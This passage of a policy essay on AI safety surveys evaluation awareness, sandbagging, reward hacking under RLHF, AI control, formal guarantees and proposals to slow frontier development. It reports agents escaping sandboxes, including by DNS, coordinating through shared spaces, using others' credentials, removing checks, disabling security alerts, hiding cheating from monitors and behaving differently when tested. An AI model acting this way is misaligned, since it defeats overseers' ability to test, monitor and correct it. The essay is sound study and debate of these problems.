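Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. A developer that tests one agent will almost certainly see no escape. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that at least one gets out is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%, but usually only one or two will. If they share a message board, the first one out can tell all the others how it escaped. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the help that agents gave each other with harder steps, but it shows why a developer can't simply multiply a single-agent result by the number of agents.

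OpenAI's agents have also communicated outside the package server. Some that couldn't find files they needed left requests for other agents in an internal code repository, according to Business Today's *From rogue uploads to hallucinated data*. Another group took over a German wiki. It seems that agents will use any shared space they can write to, so we may learn little about how they would use one space from a test that closes off another.

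OpenAI now tests for some of this. *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December, lists a test of whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. That test measures how one agent responds to a bad request. To learn what a thousand agents do together over several days, a developer has to run them for that long, which is expensive and, as OpenAI found in July, can be dangerous.

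Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology wants to widen the object of study much further. He works in system safety, which studies how accidents arise in complex systems such as nuclear plants and aircraft. In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he argues that engineers can approve a piece of software only if somebody understands what it should and shouldn't do. That is possible for software with one job, but a general-purpose model ends up in countless products, and nobody can write down everything it should and shouldn't do in all of them. Engineers call this the "curse of flexibility", and it gets worse when the businesses that build on a model can't look inside it.

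Dobbe concludes that harm comes from the way a model interacts with people, other software and its surroundings, so a certificate for the model alone can't rule it out. He also fears that certificates would help companies keep their products secret. He cites the Peanut Corporation of America, whose chief executive told staff to retest contaminated peanuts until they got a negative result, and nine people died. An AI company that kept retesting a faulty monitor until it passed would be making the same mistake.

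A recent case at OpenAI fits his argument well. A user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. The instruction was harmless and the agent obeyed it as it had interpreted it, so a test of obedience might have scored the agent well despite the disabled alerts.

Some of the 2023 essay is out of date. The July agents needed considerable skill to find unknown flaws in commercial software, which contradicts the essay's claim that the real safety risks of complex models have nothing to do with their capabilities. Dobbe's case against certification also goes too far, because a test of the model alone can still show what a thief could do with stolen weights. Kalkar and colleagues propose limiting every finding to the version and setting tested, which would meet much of his objection without abandoning model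 testing.

Andrew Strait, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a milder version of the complaint, that alignment has become a substitute for the whole of AI safety. The 27 June alert supports his view, because even a perfect measurement of the model's alignment would not have helped OpenAI's on-call staff find out who could stop the run.

### Tests that models recognise

AI researchers call a model's recognition that it is in a test "evaluation awareness". In a study for OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that models behaved worse in tests than elsewhere. The obvious fear is the reverse, that models will behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

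They gave six models long tasks in which an agent meets a warning and must decide whether to respect it, then compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

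The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they recognized it as a test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading. A model that makes this mistake may treat a genuine warning as a trick.

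Guesses and success could be correlated for some other reason, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's correct purpose or a false one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. This experiment is better evidence than the original comparison, which covers only six models and matches tests to real cases roughly.

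Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. The test can therefore help a developer choose the safer of two models, even though it gives the wrong failure rate for both. But a regulator that wants to enforce a 95% standard needs an accurate failure rate.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an outside experiment that found the more familiar problem of a model behaving better when told it is being tested. A researcher put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding a sentence that said this was a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

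Fable 5.2 had also looked remarkably honest on the researcher's wider set of tests, with a cheating rate of about 10%, compared with about 30% for the next best model. But in some runs that looked clean at first, it had misdescribed its own solution. It also cheated on a separate programming task that had exploitable flaws and an unusually high target score. The researcher calls these findings very tentative because the work took only a couple of days and the added sentence was tested in just one environment.

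If recognition always had the same effect, researchers could correct for it. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests, and breaks a rule in 2% of the tests it recognises and 10% of the others. The test would report:

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

The real rate, 10%, is almost three times as high. But in OpenAI's study the error was in the opposite direction, so no standard correction will work for every model and test.

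Anthropic also admits that its measures of recognition are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can tell, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company worries about "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on a test of dangerous abilities. This would especially damage the frameworks, because a hidden ability never triggers the safeguards meant for it.

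OpenAI's answer is to combine three kinds of evidence, each with different weaknesses.

| Method | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Whether a known problem is getting better or worse | Models may recognise them, and they miss unknown problems |
| Observation of training and real use | How models behave in real work | Monitors miss some failures, and rare ones may take a long time to appear |
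| Auditor agents that look for misconduct | Rare or dangerous failures | They don't show how often a failure happens in real use |

The auditor agents try many variations of a task and adapt to each response. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. OpenAI wants this work to become a core source of evidence for its safety cases. It also warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next.

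### Weak tests of ordinary conversation

Many safety tests are poor even when the model does not detect that it is being tested. In a paper published on 13 November, Anthropic criticised tests that ask a single question and count refusals, Business Standard reported. A model that refuses every question about suicide could score very well on such a test while failing people who need a kind reply and directions to human help.

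Single-question tests also miss requests that become harmful gradually. In Anthropic's example, a user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question seems innocent, but the conversation as a whole reveals a romance scam. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to each answer. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point. Developers should also count unnecessary refusals, so that a model can't pass by refusing too often.

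Cisco, which sells security products, found that a longer conversation can make a large difference to how often attackers get a model to do something forbidden. It compared attacks that used one message with attacks that used several.

| Model | One message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude models | 2.19–3.64% | 11.16–16.20% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

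Newer models have replaced GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, but a framework that relied on one-message tests would have had the same weakness.

Anthropic also warns about using AI models to grade the answers, which is often the only affordable way to check thousands of conversations. These graders tend to give higher scores to longer answers and to models from their own developer. They may also approve an answer that gives harmful information because it contains a warning. Developers can fix much of this now with longer conversations, fresh questions and human checks on the graders.

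### What training rewards

Better tests would help a developer find misconduct, but Paul Christiano thinks current training methods produce it. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. He later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He made his argument in a personal capacity in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026.

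MeteoWeb's *Il rischio di un controllo da parte dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) summarises his reasoning that developers keep the models that score highest. On some tasks, cheating is the easiest way to get a high score, so training can reward it. Developers then punish the cheating they catch, but this can teach a model to cheat more carefully. In the published version of the lectures, Christiano and Wiblin add that nobody can yet rely on any of the available fixes.

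A small calculation shows how punishment can backfire. Suppose a model gets 1 point for passing a task and loses k points if a checker catches it cheating, which happens with probability c. When the model can't pass honestly, its expected score from cheating is:

(1 − c) − c × k

An honest failure scores 0. If the penalty k is 5 and the checker catches 20% of crude cheating, the expected score for crude cheating is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so training discourages it. But if the model sometimes cheats in a subtler way that the checker catches only 5% of the time, the expected score for that is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.7, so training strengthens it. The penalty would have to exceed 19 points for training to discourage the subtler cheating.

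A penalty this heavy also punishes honest work when the checker is wrong. If the checker wrongly flags 2% of honest successes as cheating and the penalty is 20, the average reward for an honest success falls from 1 to 0.58. It's usually better to improve the checker or remove impossible tasks, so that the model has less to gain from cheating.

Christiano's main evidence is the attack on Hugging Face. According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), he attributes both the agents' cheating and their efforts to hide it to training that highly rewards good results. He thinks the episode unfolded almost as an AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't see people as obstacles and didn't aim to take full control.

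OpenAI reviewed its own training and found that it had rewarded similar conduct, which supports the first part of his argument. An earlier OpenAI experiment supports the part about punishment. When researchers penalised the o3-mini model for writing that it intended to cheat, it kept cheating but stopped admitting it, according to Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory*.

Other evidence is less favourable to Christiano. In OpenAI's simulation of the July attack, Astra never attacked the security systems as GPT-5.6 Sol had, so newer training may have removed the habit. Christiano could fairly reply that Astra might have recognised the simulation, but if cheating and its absence both count as support for the theory, no result can count against it. Hsu and Arnesen found that their models behaved better in real use than in tests, which does count against a simple version of the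 theory. Records of what training actually rewarded would be a stronger check, and Apollo Research is due to examine some of them at OpenAI.

The step from cheating on tests to taking over is the most disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, largely shares Christiano's worry but lists ways that cheating could fall short of a takeover. A model might stop once it had a high score, or avoid seizing control because the risk was too great. People might also notice in time to stop it.

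Christiano's risk estimates have risen quickly. In September, he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year at 4%, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). By late November, he thought it was closer to 10% than 1%. He says any such number is a subjective opinion. His point about training doesn't depend on the number, because a model that hides its errors is a problem for its users even if it never threatens anyone else.

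Christiano has no ready replacement for current methods. He told reporters that RLHF "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. The Alignment Research Center, which he founded, is working on a theoretical alternative, but he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than 50%. For now, developers can monitor what models learn during training. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment during a training run and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause it.

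### Designs that come with a guarantee

Some researchers would rather start from a different kind of system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Russell and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes one with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification as long as the world model is right, and other people can check that proof.

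A proof would be much stronger than a test because it covers every case the world model describes, including cases nobody thought to try. But even a flawless proof that an agent can't reach the internet does not protect against that if the world model omits DNS, the route OpenAI's agent used in September.

If e is the chance of harm when the world model is right, and d is the chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters, the total chance of harm is at most:

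e + d

If the proof reduces e to one in a million but d is one in a hundred, the developer can guarantee only a bound of about one in a hundred. Better mathematics would barely lower that bound until somebody has a more accurate description of the world.

Writing the specification is just as difficult. Engineers can define "no connection to an outside computer" quite precisely, but nobody has an equally precise definition of harming a person, which the specification for an AI doctor or political adviser would need. Proofs about very large neural networks are also far harder than proofs about small, conventional programs.

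In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a different design called Scientist AI, which would try to explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, stating how uncertain each answer was. Since the system would have no goals of its own, it should have no reason to cheat for a high score. It could also estimate the risk of an agent's proposed action and block the action if the risk was too high.

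The obvious difficulty is that companies want AI that takes actions. Someone could ask a Scientist AI which action would best achieve a goal and have another program take that action, and the two together would be an agent. A Scientist AI would also have to estimate its own uncertainty well in situations unlike its training data, where ordinary models can be badly wrong.

Dalrymple used to lead a British research programme on formal proofs of AI safety, but he now puts more hope in AI systems that recognise shared ideas of good and defend them together. His reason, which he gave on The Cognitive Revolution podcast in *Alignment with Awakening* (July 2026), was largely political. He no longer thinks the world will coordinate on using AI safely, though he still considers proofs essential. His change of mind is therefore only weak evidence that the technical programme has failed.

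Developers can use proofs sooner on the simpler software around a model. Programs that decide which network addresses an agent may contact, or that cut off a cancelled job, are small enough to specify clearly. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend similar guards. Such guards would reduce how much a developer has to trust the model, though they wouldn't make the model itself trustworthy.

### The case for present methods

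Supporters of current research can point to progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. David Bau of Northeastern University told Yascha Mounk, in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, that neuroscientists can spend five years studying a handful of neurons, while computer scientists can examine billions of signals in an artificial network within minutes. Making sense of all those signals is difficult. Bau wants to find out what information a model has and which of that information affects its decisions.

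This could help when models recognise that they are being tested. A researcher who could find a model's internal representation of "this is a test" might see whether it affected the model's behaviour, without relying on what the model wrote. OpenAI already uses probes of internal activity in its monitoring, and Goodfire is applying similar tools to its training runs. But a probe finds only the patterns its designers have learned to look for, so finding nothing doesn't prove that a model is safe.

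AI could also speed up safety research. In August, Anthropic introduced TASTE, a test of how well a model judges proposals for this research. The model it tested agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. If each question were a choice between two proposals, guessing would score 50%, so 60% would be a modest result. Knowing how often the researchers agree with one another would also help in interpreting the score.

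An automated researcher may be good at fixing faults that people have already identified and can measure. It's much harder to check whether it would notice a new kind of fault, or report one in itself. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* warns that a misaligned model doing this work could make later models less safe in ways that are hard to detect. The institute is working with Anthropic on simulations to test for this.

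Stephen Casper, who is joining Harvard as a professor of public policy, told Liron Shapira in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* that he wants less research on making superintelligent systems follow their creators' goals. He worries less about rogue AI than about a handful of companies controlling extremely powerful systems, and an AI that obeys its owner perfectly could make that danger worse. His objection applies less to research on better containment and more trustworthy tests, which would also help the regulators he wants to keep those companies in check.

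It's hard to say how much companies spend on safety research. CFG says it gets "only a fraction" of the resources that go into making AI more capable, but gives no figure. OpenAI's 20% computing cost for monitoring is an operating expense, so it doesn't measure research spending.

Any percentage would also depend on what a company counts as safety. RLHF began as a way to make models do what people want, but Geoffrey Hinton says it also made today's chatbots possible and gave OpenAI a huge advantage over Google. If a law required companies to spend a fixed share of their research budgets on safety, they could meet much of the requirement by relabelling work they already do to improve their products.

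## Is a slower pace part of the answer?

Better tests and training methods take time to develop, and a company may build its next model before researchers have learned how to check the last one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that political institutions move slowly compared with AI. He writes that in four years, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

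If models improve faster than the methods for checking them, a framework will eventually require safeguards that nobody knows how to build. The company must then either stop development or lower its standard. People who want a slower pace think this could happen soon, because AI systems are doing a growing share of the work of building their successors.

### How checking falls behind

As an invented example, suppose a company needs six months to learn how to test and control each new model, and builds a new one every six months. It can just keep up. Then AI help cuts the building time to three months, but checking still takes six. After two years the company has built eight models and properly checked four. If building takes g months and checking takes s months, and g is shorter, the number of unchecked models after t months is:

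t/g − t/s

Stopping once for six weeks reduces the backlog only from 4 to 3.5. Waiting after every model reduces it more because models are then built more slowly.

| Wait after each model | Months per model | Unchecked models after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 |
| 14 days | About 3.5 | About 2.9 |
| 60 days | About 5 | About 0.8 |
| 90 days | About 6 | About 0 |

AI could also speed up checking, and if checking took three months as well, there would be no backlog. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not enough to match the possible acceleration in training, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

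Pachocki (2026) gives some evidence for this in *An Alien Mind*. OpenAI's main way of checking how models behave in unfamiliar situations is to read their written reasoning, and he says the company can rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages during training. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any of it down. So progress that makes a model more capable can also make it harder to monitor. But he also says Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, so safety work is making progress too.

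### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including Pachocki's and Amodei's.

The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it would not limit anything yet. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories believe the world currently lacks those tools. They want the "option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supports the request and would go somewhat further.

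This caution probably made the letter easier to sign, because someone who thinks a slowdown would be a mistake today can still want governments to be able to arrange one later.

### Amodei's waiting period

By September, Amodei wanted companies to slow down. He thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study that behaviour directly. He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

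His urgency comes partly from the July attack. He worries that within six to twelve months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He is guessing about future abilities, but his scenario doesn't require future models to behave any worse than the July agents did.

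In November Amodei gave more detail. The law would set an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to help build the next ones, and a qualified agency could extend it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that companies could use the new model for safety work during the wait. A regulator could also block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to limits on computing power, but he hasn't proposed any thresholds.

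The real delay would be shorter than the waits in the table, because a company could keep building the next model with its older ones during the wait. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the wait would mainly give human researchers time to examine the new model before it influenced its successor.

### Pachocki's limit

Pachocki wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. On 22 November he proposed a common limit that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models better.

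Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants to base the limit partly on how well a model predicts text. Before each token (a word or part of a word), the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A perfect predictor would score 0, and a model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score 0.69. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code. The middle column below converts those scores into typical probabilities, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

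| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold fluent conversations |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step |
| 0.76 | 47% | A later model began to solve open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | OpenAI expects new abilities but doesn't know which |

The scores change little while the abilities change a lot, and Pachocki says nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear where. This is a good reason to stop at an agreed point and see which abilities have appeared. But he hasn't said where the first limit should be. The range in the last row is an extrapolation, not his proposed ceiling, as Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out.

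The measure also misses everything a model learns after pre-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart. A limit that stopped OpenAI's models from predicting text better than GPT-4 would therefore have allowed most of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and also wants other measurements, which a limit would have to rely on heavily.

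### Christiano and the case for a halt

Paul Christiano thinks that if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50%. He expects realistic precautions to reduce that, but still considers the remaining risk exceptionally high. In the edition of his lectures he produced with Wiblin, he says the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security, governance and risk management to slow down more sharply later.

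The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence by international agreement. More than 50,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's similar call for a prohibition, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. These campaigners don't think a company can make superintelligence acceptable by delaying it three months to run more tests.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would limit it | For how long | When work could resume |
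|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nothing yet | Governments, once the tools exist | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei | Use of a new model to build its successor; models above capability thresholds | Regulators, under a law | 60 to 90 days at first for the wait; no fixed period for the thresholds | After the wait, or when safety has caught up |
| Pachocki | Models beyond a common limit | Developers, by agreement | No fixed period | When monitoring reaches an agreed milestone |
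| Christiano | The overall speed of development | Companies and governments, with international coordination | No fixed period | When the world can manage the risk and brake again if necessary |
| MIRI | Development of superintelligence | Governments, by international agreement | No fixed period | When people know how to build it safely |

### An agreement that looks like a cartel

OpenAI illustrates the problem of slowing alone, which is a prisoner's dilemma. On 6 September, the day Pachocki called for slowdowns, the company also announced that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they worked themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Pachocki says OpenAI focuses on automating its research because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but he doesn't think greatly accelerating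 that research is the right choice for everyone collectively.

An agreement could solve it, but competition law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to sell less or to hold back products. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to release anything for three months, their customers would have fewer choices, and good intentions might not protect the companies in court. An agreement on how to test models would be easier to defend because each company could still decide when to release. The agreements that would slow development most are the riskiest legally. Amodei admits that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

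A law avoids most of this problem, since the companies would obey a regulator instead of making a deal with one another. It would also cover companies that refuse to cooperate, which is why Amodei considers regulation the most effective way to slow down. Laws take time, so he wants companies to work on voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

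No other developer had publicly joined Pachocki's proposal when The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) covered it. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reported that Altman has suggested discussing it as part of the standards companies promised under the White House Accord. Government participation might help, but it wouldn't automatically make a deal between rivals legal.

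### What an inspector could check

Rivals are more likely to keep an agreement if they can see that everyone else is keeping it. Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to this, but some of the proposed limits would be hard to check even from inside a company.

To enforce the waiting period, an evaluator would need to know which model each team was using and what for. The exemption for safety work makes this harder. Pachocki says progress on alignment has generally been closely connected with progress in AI as a whole. An engineer using a new model to improve the monitoring of a training run could also find a way to make the run more efficient, and honestly call the whole project safety research. Depending on how strictly the evaluator applied the exemption, it would block some useful safety work or let much of the forbidden work continue.

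Pachocki's limit has the advantage of using a number, but companies test on different data and divide text into tokens differently. To compare models, evaluators would have to run them all on the same secret text and adjust for the differences in tokens. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) also reports that the proposal doesn't name anyone to verify that a developer has met the milestone. If each company decides for itself that its monitoring is good enough, the limit will last only until one of them wants to exceed it.

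Elon Musk thinks that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Delayed releases would be much easier to verify than a slowdown in research, and would protect people against misuse. But they wouldn't stop a company from using its best model to build a better one, and they wouldn't have stopped the July attack, which began in testing.

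### China

Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China while restricting Chinese access to advanced chips and foreign data centres. He believes American companies can slow down without losing their lead. That would be difficult if the Western lead is only three to six months, as Neo Research estimated. If Chinese developers kept going at the same speed, a slowdown that set American companies back a year would leave them at least six months behind. Getting Amodei's extra year or two would require China to slow down as well, or export controls to hold it back much more than they do now.

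The Chinese government has reason to distrust an offer that combines limits on AI with chip controls. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should accept limits from a country that is also trying to cut off its chips. American officials could reply that they can't give up the controls until they can check what China is doing.

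The two governments are at least talking. In September, after Trump and Xi Jinping met, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and the next exchange was due by November, according to Reuters. Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other, but it doesn't limit what either country can build.

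Scientists also published a letter in October asking for international standards on containment, and a United Nations meeting is due in December. Containment may be a better place to start than speed, because neither country wants its own agents to escape and a government can improve its sandboxes without falling behind.

### The case against slowing down

Trump rejected Amodei's call, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Mark Zuckerberg doesn't think an industry-wide slowdown is necessary and pointed out in September that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. This shows that a company can hold a model back without an agreement, but a delay by Meta doesn't slow the companies ahead of it.

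A slowdown could also do harm. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he's right, many people could die waiting an extra year or two for those cures. The net loss of life would depend on how much medical progress requires newer models, since researchers could keep using current ones, and on how much safer the delay made everyone.

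Pachocki considers defence the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly. People will need powerful, aligned AI to secure their computers and stop rogue agents. If careful developers slow down while others don't, attackers may get better tools first. Amodei's exemption for safety work would preserve some of this benefit. Pachocki also says the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

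Other critics suspect the companies' motives. A slowdown could spare them some of the expense of keeping up with one another and protect whichever company is ahead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Amodei may be sincere but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he proposed slowing it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush newcomers. It also points to personal ties between Anthropic and METR, the evaluator Amodei names as an example. METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister, the company's president.

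These are good reasons not to let Amodei design the rules or choose the inspectors, but they don't show that the rules are unnecessary. He wants the law to cover only companies at the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt, though a newcomer could still find it harder to catch up. OpenAI has also given some evidence of sincerity by publishing its perplexity scores, even though they help competitors see its progress.

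Mowshowitz has the opposite complaint. He thinks Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence and that even the best current safety practices are woefully inadequate, so a somewhat slower race could still end in disaster.

### Using the extra time

All of these slowdowns except MIRI's halt would make safety frameworks more important. Somebody has to decide whether a model has reached a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough to continue, and the frameworks already describe how companies make those decisions. Pachocki wants to turn OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks into widely mandated standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Without such standards, a waiting period would end after 60 or 90 days regardless of what anyone had found.

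MIRI's proposed halt would replace a framework's rules on whether a company can build a more dangerous model. Companies would still need safeguards for the models they already have, and inspectors would need a way to recognise a forbidden model.

A slower pace also helps little if nobody uses the extra time. In the backlog example, a 90-day wait works only because the company keeps checking models at the same rate. If it moves its safety staff to new products during the wait, it will fall behind anyway. Governments would also have work to do, and if the Institute for Security and Technology is right that the necessary measurements and assessors are several years away, even Amodei's extra year or two may be too short.
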